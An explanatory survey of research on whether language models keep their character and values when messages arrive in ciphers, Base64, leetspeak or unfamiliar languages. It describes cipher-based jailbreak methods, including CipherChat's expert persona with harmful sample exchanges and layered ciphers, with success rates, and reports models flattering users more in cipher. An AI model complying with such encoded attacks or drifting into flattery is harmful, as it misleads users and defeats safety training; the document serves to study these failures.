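# Stability of AI model character and values when conversations move into ciphers, invented languages and other unusual encodings

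## What it means for a model's character to survive a change of encoding

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these programs to act as assistants, each with a stable, recognisable pattern of tone, traits and values. This pattern is the model's *character*. An assistant might be courteous and curious, ready to disagree with a user, and unwilling to help poison someone. Developers shape character mostly with ordinary text in a few widely used languages.

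People can also write to a model in a cipher, a computer code, deliberately odd spelling, a language with few written records or a language they invented, and capable models can often follow. An *encoding* is any systematic way of writing a message that departs from ordinary text. A sensible answer to an encoded message is good evidence that the model understood it, but much weaker evidence that the model is still as honest, warm and cautious as it is in ordinary text.

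### Where the character comes from

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a network processes an enormous body of human writing and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The resulting network is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author, because to continue a story about two former colleagues who want the same job, it needs some model of each colleague's goals. The paper calls the characters that a network can simulate in this way *personas*.

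A base model has no persona of its own. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that such a model may respond to "What's the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, because questions like this often come in lists. Formatting the prompt as a conversation between a user and an assistant makes an answer the more likely continuation.

Post-training makes that assistant the default. Developers give the network many dialogues and adjust the weights so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful ones less so. Marks and colleagues theorize, in their persona selection model, that this mostly refines one of the many personas learned in pre-training. Some developers then train character directly. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of this method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote about ten first-person statements for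 each persona, had a larger model answer prompts in that persona, and trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. They then trained the smaller model on descriptions it wrote of itself and conversations it held with itself. All of this training is *fine-tuning*, which means further training a finished model on a chosen set of examples.

Anthropic considers Claude's character training part of alignment because a model's traits determine how it reacts to new and difficult situations. A message in cipher is one such situation, and post-training data prepare a model poorly for it. *Multi-SFT* (2026) describes a heavy bias towards English as a pervasive limitation of existing instruction-training datasets. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that adding one other language beat English-only post-training in 75% of configurations, even on tests in English. Those tests measured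 mathematics and software tool use, not tone or values. But the data that teach a model its skills as an assistant also teach it much of its manner, and they cover few of the ways people can write. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* raises the possibility that training for consistent values works better in languages with abundant data. If so, it should be close to its least effective in an obscure cipher.

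### Character, persona, tone and values

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published description of what it wants Claude to be, includes examples of character, persona, tone and value commitment. The *character* Anthropic hopes Claude will show across all its interactions includes curiosity, warmth, playful wit, directness and a deep commitment to honesty. A *persona* is the speaker that the model enacts at a given moment. A business may deploy Claude as "Aria from TechCorp", with another name and personality, but the underlying principles should stay the same. *Tone* is manner of speaking, and it may be more playful in a casual chat and more precise in technical work. A *value commitment*, such as being "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", should hold whatever the tone.

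Askell and colleagues ask that a model's character and values stay fundamentally stable across contexts, and list creative writing, philosophy, technical problems and difficult emotional conversations. These contexts differ in subject, so applying the requirement to a change of alphabet goes beyond their list, though the extension seems natural.

Some variation is normal even in plain text. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's values as the normative considerations that its replies state or demonstrate, and found 3,307 of them in hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude. Some, such as transparency, appeared across contexts, while others varied with the context. *Drift* therefore refers only to a measurable shift in persona, tone or values away from the model's default in plain text. It can occur without any encoding. Understanding AI describes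 how, once a chatbot affirms a user's false belief, that reply becomes part of the text it continues, which makes a second such reply more likely. A fair test of an encoding has to compare conversations of similar length, so that this effect isn't mistaken for an effect of the encoding.

Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of a model's character. Maiya and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to buy steroids. The original Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, declines in one flat sentence. A version with sarcastic training jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a poetic version talks about rivers carving stone. None of the three helps, so counting refusals would miss differences that any user would notice. To measure the rest of a model's character, Maiya and colleagues told the model to adopt one of two traits without saying which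 it had chosen, then had another model guess the trait from the reply. They used 25,000 such replies to rank about 150 traits by the model's preference.

### Kinds of encoding

Encodings differ in how much work they leave to the reader. Altered spelling leaves little, because most of the word is still there. Leetspeak swaps letters for digits or symbols of similar shape, such as 4 for A or 3 for E. Swapping in look-alike letters from other alphabets is similar but harder to notice.

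Base64 turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, which makes words unrecognizable. But it follows one published rule that is common in technical text on the web, so a model can know it in advance. A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a key. The simplest form, the Caesar cipher, shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. With a shift of three, "Is my plan good?" becomes "Lv pb sodq jrrg?". Familiarity matters a great deal. Guo et al. found in *All Code, No Thought* that even leading models struggle to reason in lesser-known ciphers but manage well in rot13, the common shift by thirteen. When the key is arbitrary, the model usually has to learn it from examples.

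A model needs vocabulary and grammar to use a low-resource language, meaning one with little text in the training data, and it may have learned only a little of each. It can't make up for the gap with a decoding trick. With an invented language, the model has no vocabulary or grammar until someone supplies them.

Codes and ciphers are *meaning-preserving transformations*, reversible rules that change how a text looks but not what it means. Translation can't be exactly reversed, and speakers of different languages have their own ideas about politeness and bluntness. For that reason, Anthropic is unsure how much of the variation it measured between languages is undesirable. A Caesar cipher has no such customs, so if a model becomes more deferential in one, custom can't be the cause. Ciphers therefore test character more cleanly, though tests across languages matter to more people.

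### What the model receives

A tokenizer splits text into *tokens*, pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives these rather than the letters themselves. Developers usually build the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pairs of pieces in a large sample of text. Frequent words end up as single tokens, and rare strings remain split into several.

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) show in *Broken-Token* that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, but splits its Caesar-cipher version, which has the same length and meaning, into 294. They also rewrote about 20,000 English prompts in five encodings. On all four tokenizers they tried, a simple cut-off at a little under three characters per token separated plain from encoded text with more than 99% accuracy. Low-resource languages also take more tokens than English. Somide (2026) found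 in *The African Language Tax* that 20 African languages need a median of 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English on GPT-5's tokenizer, and that text in N'Ko, a West African script, needs 8.92 times as many. When a tokenizer's vocabulary barely covers a script, the tokens can be as small as single bytes.

The word "honest" appears many times in a model's pre-training and post-training data, so the network receives it in a familiar form. When the word is enciphered as "krqhvw", it arrives in unfamiliar pieces, and the network has to rebuild the meaning in its later computation. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) reports signs that models do decode substitution ciphers internally. It is still unclear whether the habits from post-training depend on the rebuilt meaning or on the familiar form of the word.

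### The invariance test

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, put this as a test. Take a message $x$ and its encoded form $T(x)$. Write $f(x)$ for the model's reply to the plain message and $f(T(x))$ for its reply to the encoded one. A further step, $\Pi$, decodes any reply that is in code, so that a judge sees both in the same form. Call the two readable replies $r = \Pi(f(x))$ for the plain message and $r_T = \Pi(f(T(x)))$ for the encoded one. Let $U$ be a score for skill and $A$ a score for failures of alignment, that is, of trained values. If nothing but the surface has changed, then

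$$U(r_T) \approx U(r) \quad \text{and} \quad A(r_T) \approx A(r).$$

Decoded replies should be as competent and well-behaved as replies in plain text. Li and colleagues treat this as a target and measure the average departure from it over a set of messages. Competence and behavior have no common scale, so they compare each score with its own value in plain text. For a fair comparison, they require a transformation that is reversible, simple enough to add little difficulty, and unlike both ordinary language and well-known ciphers. They found that competence survives the encoding better than trained values do, which they call the alignment-utility asymmetry.

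That last condition requires the model to learn the code first. Fine-tuning on encoded examples can teach it, but this changes the weights and may also change the model's character in plain text, so Li and colleagues test the fine-tuned model on both encoded and plain text. The alternative is *in-context learning*, in which the model learns the code from examples in the prompt and its weights don't change.

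Whether the equation holds then depends on what $A$ counts. Li and colleagues observe that earlier work mainly probes failures of refusal, and their own main experiments also count harmful replies. This focus is understandable, because lists of harmful requests already exist and judging whether a reply complied is far simpler than judging whether it was warm. But the equation may hold when $A$ counts refusals and still fail when $A$ counts frank answers.

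A harmless case makes the difference visible. A user plans to open a café in a village of 900 people, with a budget that needs 400 customers a day, and asks for frank feedback. In plain English the model praises the careful costings, points out that 400 customers is nearly half the village, and suggests redoing the sums with 60. The user then sends the same request in a cipher that the model has learned. Four decoded replies are possible, among others:

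| Outcome | Decoded reply | Skill | Values | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same judgment and tone | "Lovely work on the costs. But 400 a day is almost half the village! Try it with 60." | kept | kept | kept |
| Same judgment, flatter tone | "Customer estimate too high for population. Revise budget." | kept | kept | drift |
| More flattery | "With 400 customers a day, your café will be the heart of the village. Go for it!" | probably kept | drift | drift |
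| Misunderstanding | "Here are some tips for growing coffee in a valley." | lost | unknown | unknown |

A model's misunderstanding of an encoded message is a comprehension failure and doesn't show whether its character has changed. This matters particularly in refusal studies, because a model that can't understand a harmful request won't fulfil it and will therefore look safe.

The flattering reply could reflect a loss of skill or a drift in values. It repeats the figure of 400 and mentions the village, so the model recovered the words, but it might have missed the arithmetic, which would be a failure of skill rather than honesty. Asking separately, in the same cipher, whether 400 daily customers is plausible among 900 people would help distinguish the two. If the model answers no and still encourages the plan, its values have drifted. A single pair of replies would not prove much, though,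 because a model's answers to the same plain message differ from one run to the next.

Feedback of this kind varies in practice. In Anthropic's example, two people ask Claude about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality because Claude leans towards warmth in Hindi and rigour in Russian. For ciphers, Li and colleagues measured how often a model sides with the user against the correct answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with the cipher explained through examples in the prompt, did so in 52.0% of cases in plain text and 68.7% in cipher. That fits the flattery row of the table, but the model already sided with the user about half the time in plain text, and the setup included a one-in-ten share of harmful material in the cipher, which could have made its behaviour less restrained in general.

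Researchers can compare a model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network produces as it processes text, as well as its replies. They can collect replies that show a trait such as flattery and replies that do not, average the activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is an *activation direction* for that trait. Adding a multiple of it while the model writes is called steering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how adding more of the direction tends to strengthen the trait, while adding a negative amount suppresses it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits on two models with downloadable weights. It found that some, such as resourcefulness, were present by default and hardly increased, while flattery and exaggeration increased a great deal and a few traits resisted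 steering. Other researchers have found a direction for the default assistant as a whole, called the Assistant Axis. In work on encodings, researchers can use a direction to measure a trait without having to decode and judge the reply. However, they usually compute directions from ordinary text, and a direction that tracks flattery in English may not track it in cipher.

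## The first cipher tests and the reply from reasoning models

Researchers began testing whether trained behavior persists when text is encoded in 2023, starting with refusal. ChatGPT had been public for about half a year, and its users were already sharing *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Some told the model to play a character without scruples, and others put the request into Morse code. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried to explain in *Jailbroken* why such different tricks worked.

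They proposed two explanations. The first, competing objectives, explains much of the role play. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make those goals conflict. They explained the codes by *mismatched generalization*.

### Mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues argue that safety training data is much smaller and less varied than pre-training data. Pre-training data includes a good deal of Base64, and a large enough model learns to read it and even follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably contains no harmful requests in Base64, since hardly anyone writes to an assistant that way. So the model has learned to answer Base64 messages but has never practiced refusing them. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, and they acknowledge that they could confirm the hypothesis only indirectly.

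If they are right, the problem should appear only in models that can read the code. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from the safety tests of OpenAI and Anthropic and sent them to three models, in plain English and in many disguises. They sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, which included replies from a model that hadn't understood the request. For Base64 the results were:

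| Model | Answered in plain English | Answered in Base64 | Refused in Base64 | Unclear in Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three, answered no more harmful requests in Base64 than in English. It looked safe only because it mostly couldn't read the messages. (With 32 requests, each one is worth about three percentage points, so the gap between GPT-4 and Claude is a single request.)

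The same thing happened to the stronger models in rot13, where 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude's were unclear. Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might manage rot13, and Guo et al. found that later models do read it well. Wei and colleagues expected scale to make matters worse because safety training may not cover each new skill, and a weaker model can't monitor a stronger one if it can't read what the stronger one reads. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

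The 34% for GPT-4 comes from a version in which both the request and the reply were in Base64. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% of the time and refused 88%. The encoded request was the same, so GPT-4 must often have understood it well enough to refuse. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening words of a reply help determine whether the model refuses. A refusal in English has a familiar opening, such as an apology, which the model has probably never produced in Base64. Refusal may therefore depend on the encoding of the reply as well as that of the request.

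### CipherChat

Later the same year, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, moved whole conversations into cipher. Using a framework called CipherChat, they told the model it was a cipher expert, explained the cipher, and showed it three sample exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful requests. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in English and Chinese, with 199 requests in each of 11 areas such as crime, insults and privacy. A program decoded the replies, and GPT-4 classified them as safe or unsafe. Human checks found that GPT-4's classifications were correct 96.3% of the time on the crime requests.

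They also checked comprehension separately, which many later studies neglect. People read 50 replies per cipher and marked each as valid if it was natural and relevant. GPT-4 scored 94% in a Caesar cipher, 86% in Morse code and 100% in ASCII, the standard numerical codes for letters, but only 24% in Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48% in ASCII and zero in the other three.

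Averaged over the 11 areas, 72.1% of GPT-4's replies in ASCII were unsafe, compared with 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. In Unicode, the most effective encoding for Chinese, the rates were 45.2% and 17.4%. On the English crime requests, none of GPT-4's replies were unsafe in plain text, but 73.4% were unsafe in the Caesar cipher. The paper's title refers to this link between greater skill and less safe replies, but the link did not always hold. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the crime requests in ASCII, and none of them were unsafe.

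### A cipher condition without a cipher

The oddest result came from SelfCipher, a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was an expert on "Cipher Code" and would use it to communicate with the user. The prompt never said what Cipher Code was, and the instructions, examples, requests and replies were all in ordinary language. On the English crime requests, 70.9% of GPT-4's replies were unsafe, more than in ASCII or Morse code and slightly less than in the Caesar cipher. Yuan and colleagues report that SelfCipher outperformed the real ciphers in almost all cases, but on crime requests it had the highest rate of unsafe replies in only two of the four combinations of model and language.

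SelfCipher uses no encoding, so an encoding can't explain its result. It does share a persona with the other conditions, an expert in secret communication who, judging by the examples, answers anything. If, as Marks and colleagues think, a model infers from the prompt which character is speaking, three such exchanges are strong evidence that the speaker is not the usual careful assistant. The real-cipher conditions contain the same evidence, so their headline rates combine the effects of the cipher and the persona.

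Yuan and colleagues preferred another explanation, that models have their own "secret cipher" which the prompt evokes. They noted that GPT-4 would exchange strings of apparent gibberish under this prompt but refused to without it. When they replaced "Cipher Code" with "English" in the instructions, the unsafe rate also fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. This shows that mentioning a code matters. But a person told to talk in code would also guess that the conversation was meant to be covert, so the persona explanation can account for this result without a hidden cipher.

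Their own follow-up tests go some way towards separating the two effects. They removed the role, or replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones. For GPT-4 on the English crime requests, the percentages of unsafe replies were:

| Form of the text | Role and harmful examples | Harmful examples, no role | Role and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English (SelfCipher) | 70.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
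| ASCII | 68.3 | 57.8 | 2.0 |
| Morse code | 55.3 | 60.8 | 39.7 |
| Caesar cipher | 73.4 | 52.8 | 25.6 |

In ordinary English, the role and the harmful examples have almost no effect separately but a large effect together. Without the role, harmful examples produce 1% unsafe replies in English and more than half in every cipher, so the ciphers have an effect of their own. Some of that effect remains when the examples are harmless, at least in Morse code and the Caesar cipher, but in ASCII it almost disappears. The result doesn't carry over to Chinese, where GPT-4 without the role gave unsafe replies 2.5% of the time in one encoding and never in the other.

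The table lacks the control most needed here, a cipher with harmless examples and no role, which is the situation of someone who merely likes writing in cipher. Building this control takes some care. Without instructions, GPT-4 tended to translate an enciphered message instead of replying to it, and without examples it couldn't produce valid replies in Morse code or the Caesar cipher. A neutral instruction to reply in the same code, with harmless examples, should solve both problems. Running the same prompt in plain text would then isolate the effect of the encoding. The 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to this design.

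Wei and colleagues' earlier study already contained some evidence against a pure persona explanation. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play, refused every request in the role-play attacks but still answered 38% of the requests in Base64.

### From known ciphers to new ones

Yuan and colleagues suggested that developers extend safety training to enciphered text. This can work for known ciphers, but people can always make up new ones. In 2023 the models' limits gave some protection. When Yuan and colleagues invented a cipher by scrambling the alphabet at random, the models couldn't use it even after more than ten examples. Handa, Zhang and colleagues later found, in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, that better reasoning lets models follow newly made ciphers and so makes them more vulnerable. Their attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b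 succeeded 60% of the time, and 72% when they layered several ciphers.

### Decoding first and judging afterwards

Better reasoning can also help a model to refuse. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its *chain of thought*, before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) introduced a way to train such models to reason about safety rules in those steps. OpenAI blamed earlier failures on models having to answer at once and having to work out what was wanted from large sets of labelled examples, without being shown the rules behind the labels.

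A model that learns only from examples can pick up the wrong feature of them. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that standard refusal training makes models rely on superficial shortcuts, which then fail on unfamiliar attacks. Safety improved markedly as its researchers drew more replies to each request and kept the best one. So the models had the relevant knowledge, but refusal training had not taught them to use it reliably. This refines the 2023 hypothesis, since a model that complies with a harmful request in cipher may still be able to recognize the harm.

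Deliberative alignment is meant to make models use that knowledge. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model requests along with the relevant passages of OpenAI's written policy, and records the model's reasoning and replies. Next it deletes the policy passages from these records and fine-tunes the model on the rest, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that is given the policy scores the replies.

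OpenAI's main illustration uses a cipher. A user sends o1, its first model trained in this way, a request in rot13 for help hiding payments from the police. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message letter by letter, restates it in English, notes that the user seems to be trying to get around the policy, checks the policy and refuses.

o1 has therefore decoded the request into plain English before judging it. In the notation of the invariance test, the model recovers $x$ from $T(x)$ and applies its training to $x$. Developers no longer have to cover each encoding in safety training, provided that the model decodes correctly and then checks the request against the policy. A model can decode correctly and still skip that check. gpt-oss-20b is also a reasoning model, and its skill at decoding made the attacks of Handa and colleagues possible.

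Beyond that one example, OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a set of jailbreaks and a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. o1 resisted more of the jailbreaks without refusing more of the harmless requests. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found that slower, more deliberate reasoning also made ordinary models safer, whether it came from prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the benefit isn't limited to OpenAI's method.

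There is less evidence on encodings in particular. OpenAI's announcement reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training, but gives no figures and no separate result for ciphers. The rot13 example doesn't make up for this, because rot13 is among the best-known ciphers, and Handa and colleagues think it likely that newer safety training includes common ciphers. If o1 had been trained on them, its refusal would show that the training worked, but would be little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar cipher.

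In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi raises a related doubt about the jailbreak scores, arguing that the attacks were essentially designed against models without this training and that attackers will adapt to a model that reasons about policy.

Refusal has long been weaker in languages with little training data. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* extended a safety training method for reasoning models, which uses about 1,000 examples, to several languages. Training on translated chains of thought beat English-only training, often even on English tests. This is some evidence against the assumption that a model can learn its safety reasoning in English and apply it in other languages, though the experiment was too small to be strong evidence.

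### Rules, values and tone

Whether this concerns values depends on how much one reads into a written policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes the document that the model studies as a list of desired values and behaviors. thezvi is more skeptical and compares the method to telling a person to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. That helps if the person already agrees with you about what is right and the manual expresses it well, but otherwise it only makes them comply with the manual more carefully.

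Deliberative alignment should protect a model's conduct in encoded conversations when a written rule covers that conduct and the model thinks to check it. A request to hide money from the police prompts that check in any code the model can read. A request for frank feedback on a business plan for a village café probably doesn't, because no content policy forbids praising a bad plan. A model could therefore refuse every harmful request in rot13 and still flatter users more than it does in English.

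Teaching broader values doesn't necessarily make them apply in more situations, either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested extra training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The choice of documents changed the model's behavior on tests close to that material, but made little difference in ordinary chat or agentic tasks. These tests didn't involve ciphers, which would take the model further from its training data.

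The early studies contain almost no evidence about tone. Wei and colleagues scored whether a reply was on topic and deliberately ignored its quality. Yuan and colleagues tested SelfCipher on a standard set of harmless instructions, and nearly all the replies were valid and successful. However, they didn't score tone, and SelfCipher involves no real encoding.

The closest thing to an observation about tone is an aside by thezvi, who found o1's reasoning about the rot13 message "square" and "terminally uncool" and couldn't imagine Anthropic's Claude models reasoning the same way. This is one reader's impression of one chain of thought, with no plain-text version for comparison. The reply was a one-line apology and refusal, written in English, as the user had asked, so o1 never had to convey a tone in cipher.

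## How well models read encoded text, and what they do when they cannot

OpenAI's o1 had to decode the rot13 request before checking it against a policy. A model that decodes a message wrongly may well answer a different request from the one it was sent. Tests of reading skill don't measure tone or values, but they show which models and encodings are worth testing for changes in either.

### Known encodings

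Base64 is harder to read than a cipher that swaps single letters, because a letter has no fixed counterpart. Base64 takes three characters at a time, writes them as 24 binary digits, splits those into four groups of six and gives each group a symbol. The symbols that encode a letter therefore depend on its position and its neighbours.

*Base64Bench*, a test from October 2025, measured how accurately models convert text into Base64 and back without tools or written reasoning. Its 1,700 texts ranged from common words to random strings thousands of characters long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the conversions exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, got 65.8%. Counting answers at least 95% similar to the target raises the two Claude scores to 91.6% and 89.7%. Models with about 8 billion weights could do very little of the task.

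These scores probably understate how well the larger models would follow a conversation, because a reader who recovers most of the letters in a sentence can usually guess the rest, which isn't possible with a random string. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of steganography (hiding information inside text that looks innocent), Claude recovered 86 of 87 messages written in plain Base64, and GPT and Gemini recovered all 87. In hexadecimal, another standard computer code, Claude recovered 53 of 56 messages, and GPT and Gemini each recovered 55.

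The gap between large and small models is wide in other ciphers too. Gross, Kaya and colleagues had four models write common words such as "water" in ten ciphers, without reasoning first (*Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*). GPT-5 got 299 of 300 answers right, Qwen 3 8B got 66, Gemma 2 9B got 53 and Llama 3.1 8B got 20. The scoring was strict, and many of the wrong answers from Gemma and Llama were only a character or two off. Still, many experiments on encodings use models as small as these three, which researchers can download and inspect, and in most of those experiments the model may be unable to read the text.

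Some encoded messages don't get a normal reply, even from a model that could read them. *Base64Bench* left out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 because they refused the task or set off output filters too often. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent four chatbots a harmless rot13 message asking them to call the user Christopher. The chatbots from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google did so, but a safety filter paused the chat with Claude Opus 4.6. According to an Anthropic help page, Base64 and similar content can trigger such filters by mistake. A single message can't show how often this happens, but counting the paused chat as a refusal by Claude would confuse the filter's behavior with the model's.

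### Reasoning in an unfamiliar form

Reading a message in cipher is easier for a model than reasoning in one. Guo et al. tested 28 ciphers on up to ten models and found that accuracy can fall when a model has to reason in a cipher. *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn languages from prompts, cites this work as evidence that models can't consistently reason in a simple shift cipher even when they have its rules. Missed arithmetic is therefore a realistic explanation for the flattering reply in the café example.

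Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss in *LINGOLY-TOO* when they changed only spelling. They took 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. They consistently swapped the letters of that language while keeping each puzzle solvable by the same steps. The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles, and no model scored above 0.48 on the respelled ones. Written reasoning helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the respelled puzzles with it and 0.30 without it.

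Part of that loss is unrelated to decoding. A model that already knows Welsh can solve a Welsh puzzle by translating, and respelling removes this shortcut. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either original or respelled puzzles. Performance was 5.7% lower on the respelled ones, probably because the text looked strange. The study used six fairly easy puzzles, so the human figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, but it suggests that unfamiliar-looking text can lower performance even for readers who lose no shortcut.

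### Learning a new code from examples

It's hard to tell whether a model has worked out a new code from the prompt or just guessed well from what it could still recognize. *ICL CIPHERS* separates the two by comparing a reversible substitution with an irreversible one. It swaps words and pieces of words, not single letters. The reversible version might replace "school" with "apple" every time it appears, while the irreversible version replaces each "school" with a different random word.

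Call the substitution $c$, and let $h(x)$ be the right answer for a plain sentence $x$. A model that sees only the encoded sentence $x' = c(x)$ can still, in principle, reach the right answer by computing

$$h(c^{-1}(x')) = h(x).$$

The irreversible version has no inverse $c^{-1}$, so a model can succeed on it only by using unchanged words and other clues. The difference in accuracy between the two versions therefore roughly measures how much the model learned about the code.

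The difference is small but fairly consistent. One task was to decide whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, with 60% of the vocabulary swapped and 20 solved examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B was right 64.7% of the time in the irreversible version and 72.3% in the reversible one. With 50 examples, the gap grew from 7.6 points to 10.1. Across four small models and four tasks, with 20 examples each, the gap ranged from slightly below zero to 9.5 points. A 70B version of Llama did better overall, but neither it nor a version with post-training had a larger gap.

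The model's 64.7% accuracy on text that nobody could have decoded is well above the 50% or so expected from guessing between two answers. A right answer to a simple question about a partly encoded message is therefore weak evidence that the model has worked out the code.

Models can't crack some codes. *Rashid* describes a test in which a model had to undo an unknown letter substitution without knowing the original language. When the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed English. It often tried to translate the word meanings it had been given into that language instead of deciphering the text.

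### What happens inside the model

The logit lens gives a rough view of this process by applying the network's final output step to an earlier layer, which shows what token the model would produce if it stopped there. *ICL CIPHERS* used it on Llama 3.1 8B. With more examples of a reversible substitution, the model's deeper layers began to rank the substitute above the original word. There was no such trend with irreversible substitutions. So the model had learned to predict, for example, "apple" in place of "school", though the paper calls the trends weak.

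Gross and colleagues used the same method on ciphers that their models could already write. When Llama 3.1 8B turned "water" into the leetspeak "w4t3r", the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32. The model began to split the word at layer 28 and changed the letters only in the last two layers. Gemma 2 9B was an exception in Base64, where it produced the encoded characters with no visible English stage. When decoding, the models produced the English word whole instead of letter by letter.

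If an encoded message turns into English words partway through the network, the habits that post-training attached to those words can still take effect, so the model's character may survive the encoding. But Gross and colleagues looked only at prompts that the models had answered correctly, and these asked for single words, such as "water". We can't infer from them how a model would respond to an encoded request for frank advice.

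The researchers also compared ciphers with natural languages by averaging two Llama models' internal representations of 45 prompts in each of 16 languages and ten ciphers. The ciphers clustered together. Related or widely used languages formed separate clusters, while Inupiaq, Amharic and Kalaallisut, which all have little text in the training data, lay closer to the ciphers. When the researchers added an activation direction for rot13 to Llama 3.1 8B, the model often replied in languages such as Swahili, Welsh and Somali. The direction may therefore represent something like "unfamiliar text" as much as rot13 itself.

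The clusters don't establish that ciphers and low-resource languages are the same kind of case for a model, so evidence about one may not carry over to the other. Both break into many small tokens, which could group them together regardless of how the model processes their meaning. The steering result comes only from Llama, since Qwen and Gemma either resisted the added direction or produced mostly random text.

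### Four outcomes instead of two

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, October 2026) shows how much a model's failure to read its input can distort its safety score. The study is about refusal and mentions tone only briefly. Maddula wrote 300 harmful requests with the help of a language model, put each into seven forms and sent every version to five small models (Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B), which produced 10,500 replies.

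Most earlier studies would have asked only whether each reply was harmful. Maddula used four labels. *Harmful compliance* means that the model understood the request and gave usable help, even if it began with a warning. A *safe response* means that it understood and gave no such help. *Comprehension failure* covers replies to a different task, harmless misreadings and statements that the text is illegible. *Indeterminate* is for blank, garbled or broken-off replies that can't support any other label. Simple rules picked out blank replies and short refusals, and a large model from Nvidia labelled the rest. Each row of the table covers 1,500 replies, in percent:

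| Form of the request | Harmful | Safe | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Plain text with emojis | 20.3 | 79.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Look-alike Cyrillic letters | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Leetspeak | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 | 0.7 |
| Leetspeak mixed with look-alike letters | 2.4 | 62.4 | 34.5 | 0.7 |
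| Base64 | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 | 1.3 |

Harmful replies almost disappeared in Base64 (first column), but the third column suggests that this was mostly because the models could not read the requests. Every request appears in all seven forms, so Maddula could check how the model behind each of the 343 harmful plain-text replies handled the same request in Base64. The models misunderstood 299 of these requests, responded safely to 34 and gave indeterminate replies to the other ten. Failure to read therefore accounts for 87% of the apparent improvement in safety. In leetspeak, 242 of the 343 became comprehension failures, 67 became safe and 26 stayed harmful.

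One correction is to count only the replies labeled as showing that the model understood. Of these, 1,153 of 1,496 (77.1%) were safe in plain text, compared with 494 of 496 (99.6%) in Base64. Taken at face value, these rates would mean that the models had better values in Base64 whenever they could read it.

The comparison is misleading, partly because the two figures come from different mixes of models. Mistral 7B complied with 91% of the plain-text requests and produced 85% of all the harmful replies in the study, but it misunderstood 96.7% of the Base64 requests and so contributes almost nothing to the Base64 figure. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B account for more than 90% of the safe Base64 replies, and their safe share in plain text was already about 94%. Most of the rise from 77.1% is due to Mistral's near-absence.

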